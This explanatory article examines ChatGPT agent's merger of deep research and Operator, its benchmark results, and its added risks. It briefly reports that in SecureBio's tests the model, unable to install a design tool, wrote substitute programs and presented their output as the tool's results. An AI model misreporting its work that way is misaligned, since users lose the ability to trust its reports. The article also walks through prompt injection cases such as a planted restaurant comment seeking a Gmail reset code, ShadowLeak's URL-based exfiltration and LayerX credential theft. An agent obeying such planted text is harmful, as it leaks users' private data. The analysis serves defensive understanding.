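Sun's example was a request to research restaurants and perhaps book a table. The trained model reads about the restaurants in the text browser, then switches to the visual browser to look at photographs of the food and check for free tables. Web pages usually show availability through a program that the text browser cannot operate.

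Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, so the model first had to be able to complete basic tasks on a screen. Chu said his team had spent two or three years getting models to that point. The practice tasks ranged from finding obscure facts to writing long articles. Sun said the team could reliably improve the model on any task whose result they could grade.

The training setup was harder to manage than the one for deep research, which had used only a browser and Python. Sun described running hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once, all visiting the internet, and said training sometimes failed. Chu, who put the number in the thousands, said real websites went down or reached capacity.

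The resulting model still had trouble choosing dates from a calendar on a web page. Fulford called this "just the hardest task", and nobody in the interview could explain why it was so hard.

### The hotel request again

That weakness matters for the earlier request to find the cheapest refundable hotel near a clinic, check it against a calendar and book it. ChatGPT agent could handle the request like this:

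1. It finds the clinic and reads about nearby hotels in the text browser.
2. It opens a booking site in the visual browser, enters the two dates and filters for free cancellation. A mistake with the dates here would make every later price wrong.
3. It returns to the text browser to read the full cancellation terms of the cheapest few hotels, and uses the terminal to add taxes and fees if the sites list them separately.
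4. It reads the calendar through a connector.
5. It fills in the booking in the visual browser, hands over control for the card details and asks for confirmation before it places the order.

The research assistant would have stopped after finding the prices, and the website-operating agent would have struggled to compare the terms. ChatGPT agent could also alternate between reading and operating websites. If the full terms showed that the refund period for the cheapest room ended the day before the user could confirm the appointment, it could return to the booking site and try the next room.

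### Results at launch

OpenAI reported these scores:

| Test | Task | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 68.9% | Deep research: 51.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions | 41.6% | Deep research at its own launch: 26.6% |
| SpreadsheetBench | Edit realistic spreadsheets | 45.5% | People: 71.3% |

The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose to 44.4% when OpenAI ran up to eight attempts at once and kept the one with the highest self-reported confidence. This method does not require knowing the right answer, so a product could use it, but it can take eight times as much computation for a gain of less than three points.

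The SpreadsheetBench score comes from a version of ChatGPT agent that could edit the spreadsheet file directly. Without that ability, ChatGPT agent scored 35.3%, compared with 23.3% for o3 and 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel. OpenAI graded its models with LibreOffice on a Mac, while the benchmark's creators had used Excel on Windows. This difference may have changed the results slightly.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent did modestly better than the o3 version of Operator's model on WebArena, the set of tasks on copied websites. In an internal test of professional tasks, such as analysing the competitors of an urgent-care provider, experts judged its output at least as good as a skilled person's in about half the cases.

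### What BrowseComp asks

BrowseComp, which OpenAI had published earlier in 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. One of them, which Microsoft later quoted, is about a company that has several chief executives, calls itself employee-owned and once assisted with brain surgery. Its board met 12 times in fiscal 2013, and the question is how many times it met in 2022. To answer, a system has to work out which company fits all the clues, then find the right annual report.

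According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the benchmark's creators confirmed that an early version of deep research could not solve the questions. Leaving out the questions that version could answer probably gives newer systems a slight advantage in a comparison with deep research.

OpenAI blocked websites where the model might look up the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, as it had when testing deep research on GAIA. A second model then checked everything the tools had returned in each attempt for pages whose main purpose was to give the exact answer. A manual or scholarly paper that happened to contain the answer was acceptable. OpenAI marked every flagged attempt wrong, even though most of them involved solutions that were available on several sites unrelated to the exam.

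OpenAI described this check only for Humanity's Last Exam, but BrowseComp has the same problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) warns that BrowseComp answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions, where a model can come across them while searching. Later BrowseComp scores therefore need more caution than the first ones.

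### Whether joining the products caused the gains

OpenAI wrote that combining the two products and adding more tools had "unlocked entirely new capabilities within one model." This is plausible as a claim about which tasks the system could attempt, since ChatGPT agent, unlike deep research or Operator, had all the tools for the hotel request.

The higher scores are harder to explain because, as with deep research, OpenAI changed several things at once. ChatGPT agent had a newly trained model and a terminal as well as two browsers, and in some tests it could do more computing. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it could use a browser, a terminal and up to 128,000 tokens per answer. The older models in the comparison could use Python and up to 100,000 tokens, but had no browser or terminal.

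The largest gain over deep research was also on a test that depends mostly on searching. The *BrowseComp* leaderboard page from Steel.dev, a company that provides browsers for AI agents, describes the benchmark as "not primarily a page-control benchmark." A text browser could in principle find the company with several chief executives and open its annual report, so better training could account for much of the 17-point gain on such questions. The visual browser may still have helped, since Sun said the deep research team had wanted a real browser that could load content its text browser couldn't.

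A direct test would give one model the same tasks and computing budget three times: with both browsers, with only the text browser and with only the visual browser. Then

benefit of having both = score with both − the higher of the two scores with one.

If the model scored 60% with both, 50% with text alone and 35% with the visual browser alone, the benefit of having both would be ten points over text alone. That figure would not include any benefit from training the skills together. Sun told Sequoia Capital that there was a lot of "positive transfer" between research, computer use and making slides, meaning that practice at one improved the others, but he gave no figures. Measuring that transfer would require training a separate model on each kind of task and comparing those models with the combined one.

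Two of OpenAI's launch comparisons used the same model throughout. One measured the effect of letting it edit spreadsheet files directly, and the other measured the effect of choosing among eight attempts. Neither measured the effect of removing a browser.

### BearCubs, a test of all three products

Outside researchers compared ChatGPT agent with both of its predecessors on the same questions. For *BearCubs*, Song, Thai and colleagues (2025) wrote or commissioned 111 questions about information on the live web. An agent could answer 56 of them from text alone, but the other 55 required it to handle images, video, sound or an interactive page. One question was what colour circle appears on the website Patatap when the background is pink and the user presses C. Another was the common name of the thickest tree between two university buildings.

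| | Text questions | Multimedia questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 60.7% | 10.9% | 36.0% |
| Operator | 33.9% | 12.7% | 23.4% |
| ChatGPT agent | 76.8% | 54.5% | 65.8% |
| People | 83.6% | 85.7% | 84.7% |

ChatGPT agent's gain came from more than sparing users the choice between deep research and Operator. It answered 73 questions correctly, compared with 40 for deep research and 26 for Operator. Even if those two products never succeeded on the same question, a user who always picked the right one would have got at most 66 correct answers.

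The difference came from the multimedia questions. ChatGPT agent answered 30 of these correctly, while the two older products could have answered at most 13 between them. On the text questions, picking the better of the older products for each question could have given up to 53 correct answers, more than ChatGPT agent's 43.

Song and colleagues found that ChatGPT agent was much better than Operator at playing web games, moving through three-dimensional spaces and analysing videos. This doesn't isolate the benefit of joining deep research and Operator, because OpenAI might have achieved some of the improvement by upgrading Operator alone. The researchers tested Operator in early 2025, before it received its o3-based model, and normally stopped it after 15 minutes. They gave ChatGPT agent 45 minutes because it sometimes found the right answer late. Its correct answers took a little over nine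 minutes on average, compared with about three for Operator.

The choice of questions also lowered deep research's score. The researchers removed 13 multimedia questions, mostly because deep research had found the answers in text. That was reasonable for a test of multimedia skills, but it means the 10.9% score understates how often deep research can work around a video or map on the ordinary web.

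ChatGPT agent still had difficulty with interactive databases, especially when it had to drag a slider, use a built-in filter or choose from a scrolling menu. The visual browser gave it access to these controls, but it did not use them reliably.

### Microsoft's Researcher, with and without computer use

A comparison Microsoft published in October 2025 comes closer to testing what a computer adds to a research assistant. Microsoft's Researcher already wrote reports from the web and a company's own files. *Introducing Researcher with Computer Use in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (gauravanand, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced a version with a virtual computer. The new version performed 44% better on BrowseComp and 6% better on GAIA's practical questions. These are probably relative gains, like the one Anthropic reported for its team of agents, and Microsoft did not give the underlying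 scores either.

The new version added a terminal along with the visual browser, and the post's GAIA example depends on the terminal. When asked which countries had saved more than 35% of their national income in every year from 2001 to 2010, the system downloaded a World Bank dataset and filtered it with Python, without needing to click on anything.

The underlying model may have changed as well. Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent can now take action with 'Computer Use'* reports that the earlier Researcher used OpenAI's deep research model, and Microsoft does not identify the new version's model in its post. The new version's tools were very similar to ChatGPT agent's. If Microsoft had also switched to the newer OpenAI model, its comparison would partly repeat OpenAI's own, in which ChatGPT agent scored 34% better than deep research in relative terms.

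Microsoft's result makes it more likely that a virtual computer helps with hard searches, but it doesn't show how much of the help comes from the visual browser and how much from the terminal or a better model.

### Browsing and computer use in late 2026

Newer models score far higher than ChatGPT agent did at launch, and BrowseComp now barely distinguishes the best of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol working alone and 92.2% with four agents in parallel. The 92.2% score was still the highest on Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* in autumn 2026, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 91.5% and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with 91.2%. Gaps this small could easily come from extra computing or leaked answers.

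Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are lower and further apart. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 57.2% with tools for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The original exam is also going out of use. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it as a legacy test and includes a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index. The order may have changed again, since PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

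Results on operating websites depend much more on the test. Steel.dev lists 93.0% for GPT-5.4 on Online-Mind2Web, where Operator had scored 61.3%, though the systems it lists use different tools and computing budgets. On ClawBench, which has 153 everyday tasks such as making purchases, booking appointments and applying for jobs on live sites, the best listed score is 33.3%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model is several versions old, so the newest models would probably do better.

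*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, describes the hardest of these tests for combining reading with action. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent must follow a PDF guide, read messy receipts, check orders against emails and bank records, react to an email that arrives during the work, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim.

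The 108 tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints each, so an agent can earn partial credit for unfinished work. The best agent in June 2026, using Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available credit. If every task counts equally, it earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. The same model scored 83.5% on a revised version of the original OSWorld.

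In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. That score includes partial credit, so it is an improvement on the 54.8%, not the 20.6%. OpenAI did not say how many tasks Astra completed in full, and it used only the tasks that work without internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.6% in OpenAI's July table and 65.7% in the September one, so some of the apparent progress may come from the change in the test. Steel.dev lists 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, but that score may come from a version with modified tasks and grading.

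Partial credit shows developers which parts of a long task an agent can already do, but an expense claim with the right receipts and the wrong amount may be of very little use to a user.

*OSWorld 2.0* found that agents now failed mainly by forgetting requirements, missing new information, guessing when they should have asked and skipping the final check, rather than by clicking or coding badly. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. In the expense claim, for example, an agent may read the receipt correctly and know how to use the form, but fail to change the amount when the new email arrives.

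### Which tasks need both abilities

A task needs both abilities if the system has to compare a lot of written material and also work a site's controls. Many requests that sound like this need only one of them, sometimes with help from another tool:

| Request | What it requires | Both? |
|---|---|---|
| Brief me on next week's client meetings, using recent news | Calendar connector and text browser | No |
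| Analyse three competitors and make a slide deck | Text browser and terminal | No |
| Book a hotel I have already chosen | Visual browser | No |
| Tell me what colour circle appears on Patatap | Visual browser | No |
| Search a subscription archive through its own form and write a report | Visual browser to search, text browser to read at length | Yes |
| Find and book the cheapest hotel with suitable refund terms | Visual browser for prices and booking, text browser for terms | Yes |
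| File an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records | Long reading and a form to complete | Yes |

The first two requests resemble examples OpenAI used to introduce ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's third example was to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. That task ends in a purchase but requires reading only a few recipes, so an operating agent could do most of it. The original deep research could still be the better choice for a long report from public sources, because it gave more detailed answers by default.

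Whether a task has a side effect doesn't determine whether it needs both research and the ability to operate a website. Searching a subscription archive changes nothing on the site, but the system has to log in and fill in a form before it can read the articles. Booking a hotel that the user has already chosen has a serious side effect but needs hardly any research.

A user who asks an assistant to research a trip and then book it may want to pick from a shortlist. In that case, a research assistant can write the list and an operating agent can make the booking afterwards. But if the choice depends on prices and free rooms that appear only on the booking site, the two abilities have to work together, because each search there can send the system back to compare other hotels.

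## What ChatGPT agent added in risk by joining the two

ChatGPT agent's ability to read widely and then act made it riskier than the products it combined. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards significantly reduced the danger but that the agent's "overall risk profile is higher" because more people would use it and it had more tools. Operator had been a preview for Pro subscribers, whereas the new agent was also available on the cheaper Plus and Team plans. The added tools let one model read strangers' web pages, search the user's private accounts and act on websites during a single task.

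OpenAI also prepared for a separate danger, that the model might help someone make a biological weapon.

### How an attacker could steal data

An OpenAI help article describes a possible attack on the agent. A user asks for a restaurant for a group dinner and lets the agent check their calendar and recent emails. While reading about restaurants, the agent finds a comment planted by an attacker, with instructions to find a password reset code in the user's Gmail and send it to a malicious website. If the agent obeys, the attacker may be able to take over one of the user's accounts.

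Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had explained why such attacks work a month before ChatGPT agent came out. His argument has three premises:

1. The agent reads content that strangers can write, and can't reliably tell their instructions from the user's.
2. The agent can reach private data, such as emails or files.
3. The agent can send information out, for example by submitting a form, sending an email or opening a web address that contains the data.

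An attacker who gets text in front of such an agent can therefore use the agent's access. This kind of theft needs all three conditions. If the agent never reads strangers' content, the attacker can't give it instructions, and if it has no private data or no way to send data out, the attacker can't steal any. A single connection can meet more than one condition. An inbox, for example, holds private data, and anyone who knows the address can put text in it.

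| | Deep research at launch | Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' content | Many web pages | The pages it operates | Many web pages, plus messages it reads through connectors |
| Private data | The request and uploaded files | Accounts the user has logged in to | Logged-in accounts and connectors |
| Ways to send or change things | Page requests, with limits on addresses | Forms, messages and purchases | The same as Operator, plus limited requests from the terminal |

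Operator already met all three conditions once a user had logged in to an account, and Willison lists it among the products that had proved vulnerable by February 2025. Joining the products made this existing combination more common and gave attackers more opportunities. A connector lets the model search a whole mailbox, whereas Operator could read only what was on the screen. During longer research, the agent also reads more text written by strangers. If one page in 10,000 contained an attack, an agent that read five pages per task would encounter one in about 0.05% of its tasks, and one that read 100 pages would do so in about 1%.

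Attackers also have more reason to target ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's web browser with a built-in agent, acknowledges that such an agent becomes a "higher-value target" as it helps users get more done.

### The Rule of Two and its limits

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, turned Willison's analysis into a rule for developers. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

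- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person should approve what the agent does, or the developer should add some other reliable check.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as a deleted file or an unwanted purchase. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed this because his own version covers only data theft.

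Meta's examples show what a developer has to give up in each case. A research assistant that can fill in forms on any website runs in a browser with no logins. A travel assistant that knows the user's private details asks the user before every booking or payment and opens only addresses from trusted sources. A programming agent that can change a company's systems unsupervised reads only material whose author the company can trace.

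One objection to Meta's rule is that people want agents for tasks that need all three. To complete the earlier hotel request, the agent has to read strangers' pages to compare the hotels, check a private calendar, and send the guest's details to make the booking. The rule permits the whole task if the user approves the booking, which is roughly how ChatGPT agent worked. But Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as background work, where stopping for approval would be disruptive.

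A developer could also split the task between two sessions, one that compares hotels without access to the calendar and a new one that checks the calendar and books the chosen hotel. This loses some of the convenience of joining the products, and it works only if little text passes between the sessions. A hotel's name has almost no room for a planted instruction, but a full report written from strangers' pages might carry one into the session that has the private data.

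In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison argues that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI later took this approach in Lockdown Mode. The restriction suits a research assistant better than a booking agent, which has to send personal details to strangers to do its job.

Another objection is that the three conditions do not cover every harm. In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison disagreed with a diagram in which Meta had labelled untrustworthy input plus the ability to change things as "safe". That pair can do damage without any private data, since an agent with no logins could still post abuse on an open forum. Meta lists other harms that the rule does not cover, including the agent's own mistakes, spam and misinformation in its answers. To make the agent recommend a bad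 hotel, an attacker needs only a page that the agent will read.

### OpenAI's safeguards and what they missed

OpenAI used several safeguards together because it did not expect any one of them to stop every attack. It trained the model to ignore planted instructions and then tested the model by itself, without the other protections. These are the shares of cases in which the model resisted:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 | Operator with GPT-4o |
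|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or attempted data theft, text browser | 99.5% | – | – |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent would first have to fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

OpenAI tested the text browser on artificially generated examples and the visual browser on examples based on scenarios from red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for attacks that work, so the table does not show that the text browser was safer. As with Operator's tests, the failure rates don't apply to ordinary websites.

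Compared with the o3 version of Operator, ChatGPT agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions but slightly worse at resisting data theft. It failed a third of the tests in which the attack required it to fetch private data, and its connectors gave it access to more sources of such data.

As with Operator, automated monitors provided a second layer of protection against prompt injection. They still depended partly on people noticing new attacks, and this time OpenAI did not publish a detection rate.

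The model also asked the user to confirm consequential actions in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, about the same rate as Operator. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because many of the apparent failures came from the test itself. The rate was higher for the most serious actions, at 100% for financial transactions and for changes to who could edit a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. In eight manual tests of tasks where the agent might accidentally share sensitive data, it never shared any without the user's approval.

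Asking the user for confirmation helps only with actions that the model recognises as consequential, such as completing a purchase. Opening a web page usually isn't recognised as consequential, even though the page's address can include private data that is then sent to the site.

Training the model to refuse dangerous tasks worked less evenly. The agent refused 98.5% of requests that would invade someone's privacy and 97.0% of requests for forbidden financial activities such as gambling. It refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 98% for its predecessor, the o3 version of Operator. Refusals also do little against data theft, because users often have legitimate reasons to ask the agent to send an email or open a file.

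ChatGPT agent kept Operator's watch mode. Once the agent had opened a sensitive site, such as an email account, the user had to supervise it for the rest of the task. Watch mode applied only to the visual browser, so reading the same emails through a connector would not by itself have started it. A user could also keep the window open without paying attention, and OpenAI did not report a test of how many errors or attacks users caught while supervising.

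The terminal was a new risk, since a program can send data faster and less visibly than a model typing into a form. OpenAI limited the terminal to GET requests, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page, and allowed them only for downloading images, certain datasets and related information. This blocked most of what a program could do on the internet, but the agent could still visit other sites through its two browsers. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory at launch so that an attacker could not extract facts from the user's past conversations, though an attacker could still reach data in the current conversation and in connected accounts.

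OpenAI left part of the protection to users, advising them to enable only the apps a task needed and to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." The advice is sensible, and following it amounts to removing one of Willison's conditions whenever possible.

### Users who approve without reading

Confirmations and watch mode both depend on the user to notice a problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives evidence that users often don't. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

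Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

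If users of ChatGPT agent were as inattentive as these testers, confirmations would stop about 12% of its harmful actions (0.91 × 0.136). OpenAI had estimated about 90% for Operator.

The true figure for a shopping or travel agent is probably in between. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a dangerous command is harder to recognise than the wrong hotel. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing manual approval with the automatic check. More encouragingly, its data also show that users reject 39% of plans when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval. People seem to read more carefully when a request concerns a decision they care about, which supports OpenAI's choice to ask only before consequential actions. Even so, a user who approves an email to a restaurant may not notice that the address belongs to somebody else.

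### Prompt injection rates since the launch

Attacks now succeed much less often than when ChatGPT agent came out, although the companies' tests differ too much to form a single trend. In late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Opus 4.5 still did better than its competitors, some of which had rates as high as 92%.

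If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured 63% is much lower than 99%, so some test situations must have been much harder to break than others. But an attacker doesn't need to succeed in every situation, and can put the same text in front of thousands of agents. This is why Willison calls stopping 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade" in web security.

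Agents have also been especially vulnerable when working through a screen. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic has said browser agents are a particular concern partly because an attacker who gains influence over one can exploit the many actions it can take, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

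Results from the summer of 2026 are far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own test of 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates of 2.9% to 3.8% for instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages, the kind of attack that matters for an agent that reads strangers' pages. Direct attacks by the user succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time.

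Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test several models on 72 scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 or two other Claude models when the automatic check was on. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's equivalent check and 19.03% with full access. The test used programming agents with an added browser connection, so it left out safeguards built into the companies' own browser products. OpenAI had released a newer version of its check by the time Anthropic published the results.

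The risk can be above zero even when the score is zero. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 129 browser scenarios, 3/n is about 2.3%, so a true rate of 1% or 2% could have produced the same result. The 720 attempts repeated only 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 independent attempts would be.

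Testing against fixed sets of attacks has also misled researchers before. Willison describes an October 2025 study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost every attack. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and participants in a 500-person competition beat all 12.

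*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar result from June 2026, when the security firm LayerX got all six of the AI browsers and browser extensions it tested to hand over a user's login credentials. The six included OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's extension for Claude, and none treated the theft as a violation of its rules. LayerX used a harmless file in place of real secrets. It said that OpenAI had fixed the problem, that Anthropic's attempted fix had failed, and that Perplexity had closed the report without acting. The test came a month before Opus 5, so it does not contradict Anthropic's later figures, but it shows that a new kind of attack can defeat several companies' products at once.

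Willison said in August that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for its programming agent, but wanted more independent confirmation. Outsiders have few published results to compare. VentureBeat reviewed the companies' safety documents in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent work, including browsing, while OpenAI had published one, for connectors, and Google had published none.

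### Help with biological weapons

The other danger is that the user, rather than an outside attacker, causes the harm. Under its Preparedness Framework, its system for managing severe risks, OpenAI rates a model as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated the model as High as a precaution. Its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of that level, and OpenAI reasoned that small improvements could eventually add up to reach it.

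The published tests suggest that the model's ability to find and combine written information mattered more to this decision than its ability to act. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, found that ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on tasks that did not need many sources, and better on those that did. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on thorough literature searches, while o3 averaged 1.5. The sample was small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong.

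OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its knowledge and advice close to an expert's, but found it weaker on tasks that involved tools, partly because of technical glitches. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, especially for people who already had laboratory experience. But it also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

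The agent's ability to act did add some risk. In SecureBio's tests, the model did almost perfectly on a DNA design task that required it to write code, and partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to get around controls on obtaining a pathogen. But when it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results. SecureBio also noted that a user could combine background reading, experimental design and practical advice in one long request, which is a benefit of an agent that can keep working.

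None of these results depends much on clicking through websites. In addition, many of the comparisons were with o3, and deep research could already search and summarise scientific papers. So combining research with website operation probably explains only part of the increase in biological risk, and better research abilities could have led OpenAI to the same decision without a visual browser.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to avoid detailed, actionable advice on research with both peaceful and harmful uses. With this training alone, the model responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts written by specialists. Two automated systems then checked all of the agent's conversations. The first picked out anything about biology, and the second judged whether it was dangerous. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the second system caught 83.8% of the dangerous material,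 but about a third of what it flagged was harmless. The precaution therefore also hindered legitimate biologists, and OpenAI planned to give some vetted researchers a less restricted version.

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, gives more direct evidence about novices in a laboratory. Among its 153 participants, 5.2% of those with a model's help succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people against five. The results show no sign of a large difference, but with so few successes, one or two more in either group would have changed the comparison.

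The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, as did ChatGPT agent, so the result suggests that OpenAI's precaution may have been stricter than the danger to the public required at the time. OpenAI did not have that evidence when it decided, and the trial cannot show how much the far more capable models of late 2026 would help.

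## ShadowLeak, Lockdown Mode and private data leaving through a research assistant

In September 2025, the security firm Radware published ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's deep research that took private information out of a user's mailbox while the user was asking only for research. The attack challenges the view that a research assistant is safer than an agent because it can't fill in forms or press buttons, and so can apparently do nothing worse than write a bad report.

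### What Radware demonstrated

By June 2025, users could connect deep research to services such as Gmail and GitHub, and the February 2026 revision extended these connections. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* describes an attack through the Gmail connection that Radware's researchers Gabi Nakibly, Zvika Babo and Maor Uziel demonstrated. An attacker sends the user an innocent-looking email containing instructions for the assistant. When the user later asks deep research to summarise the day's emails or look into a subject in the inbox, it reads the attacker's email along with the others and sends personal details from the mailbox to a server the attacker controls. In the demonstration, these details were an employee's name and address.

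The user only has to connect the mailbox, allow web access and ask for the research, all of which are normal ways to use the product. They don't have to open the email, click a link or approve anything.

The user also sees no sign of the theft. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), the data leaves from OpenAI's servers and never passes through the user's computer, so an employer that monitors its own network has nothing to detect. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable* quotes Pascal Geenens, Radware's director of threat research, as saying that if the account belonged to a business, "the company wouldn't even know information was leaving".

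Deep research refused the first versions of the attack, and the researchers had to revise it several times. Radware reports that a simple version worked about half the time and that the final one worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a success rate of 50% for what appears to be the same attack, and reproduces part of the email, which outside researchers had reported to the company. Neither company says how many attempts it counted. Even a 50% success rate would be serious, because an attacker can send the same email to many people at almost no cost.

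Radware reported the attack to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version the next day. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September.

No victims are known, and Radware said it had not seen anyone use the attack outside its own tests. This is only moderately reassuring, because the attack left little evidence for victims to find. OpenAI would have been in the best position to look for earlier cases, since its own servers made the requests. In its statement to The Record, OpenAI talked about improving its safeguards and welcomed outside research.

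Radware tested only Gmail but argued that the same method would work through other connections, such as shared files, calendars and workplace chats, which is plausible because outsiders can often put text into those too. The August repair evidently left some routes open. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Babo told OpenAI in September 2025 about further weaknesses involving Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, and that OpenAI fixed them in mid-December.

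### Why opening a page can give information away

ShadowLeak worked because opening a web page sends the page's address to the website's server. Website owners commonly log these addresses, and part of an address can vary between requests. For example, an address on a weather site may include a town's name, so the site's owner can see that somebody asked about the weather there.

If an assistant requests a web address that contains a private fact, the site's owner receives that fact. This happens even if the page doesn't exist, because the fact is sent with the request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that this can also happen in the background, when software loads an image or previews a link.

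A read-only assistant, one that changes nothing in the user's accounts, can therefore still send information to a stranger. After a ShadowLeak attack, the mailbox would contain the same messages as before, so a program like WebArena's, which checks whether an agent left a website in the right state, would detect no problem. The harm is that someone else now has a copy of the data, which the user can't take back.

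Radware reported ShadowLeak a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Deep research had no visual browser at the time and could not type into a website's forms, but giving it access to private data had already created a way for that data to leak.

Clicking and typing still add danger, since an agent with those abilities can also send emails, submit forms and spend money. Not every research assistant is unsafe, either. The attack depended on all three conditions in Willison's argument about data theft, and a research assistant without private data or without an internet connection lacks one of them.

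Deep research never "only read", because it always had a command for opening pages, which reading the live web requires. The description "read-only" is misleading because it covers what the assistant can change but not what it can reveal.

### The limits in OpenAI's system card

OpenAI had foreseen this kind of theft. Its February 2025 system card for deep research said the model was trained to ignore planted instructions and was subject to a rule against composing or visiting arbitrary web addresses. Even if the model followed planted instructions, the rule should have kept it from putting private data in an address.

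OpenAI published test results for the first safeguard. The tests covered five kinds of attack, such as making the model recommend a particular website or give a random location as its answer. Some of the tests used only text and others included images. Adding up the published results gives these totals:

| Test | Successful attacks without the added safety training | Successful attacks on the released model |
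|---|---|---|
| Text only | 30 of 986 (3.0%) | 1 of 985 (0.1%) |
| With images | 18 of 161 (11.2%) | 1 of 181 (0.6%) |

These are good results, but every attack in the tests was meant to change the model's answer, not to steal data. The card describes the limit on addresses as a defense against data theft but doesn't report any test of how well it worked. OpenAI did warn that real attacks would probably be more advanced than its examples and that some risk remained.

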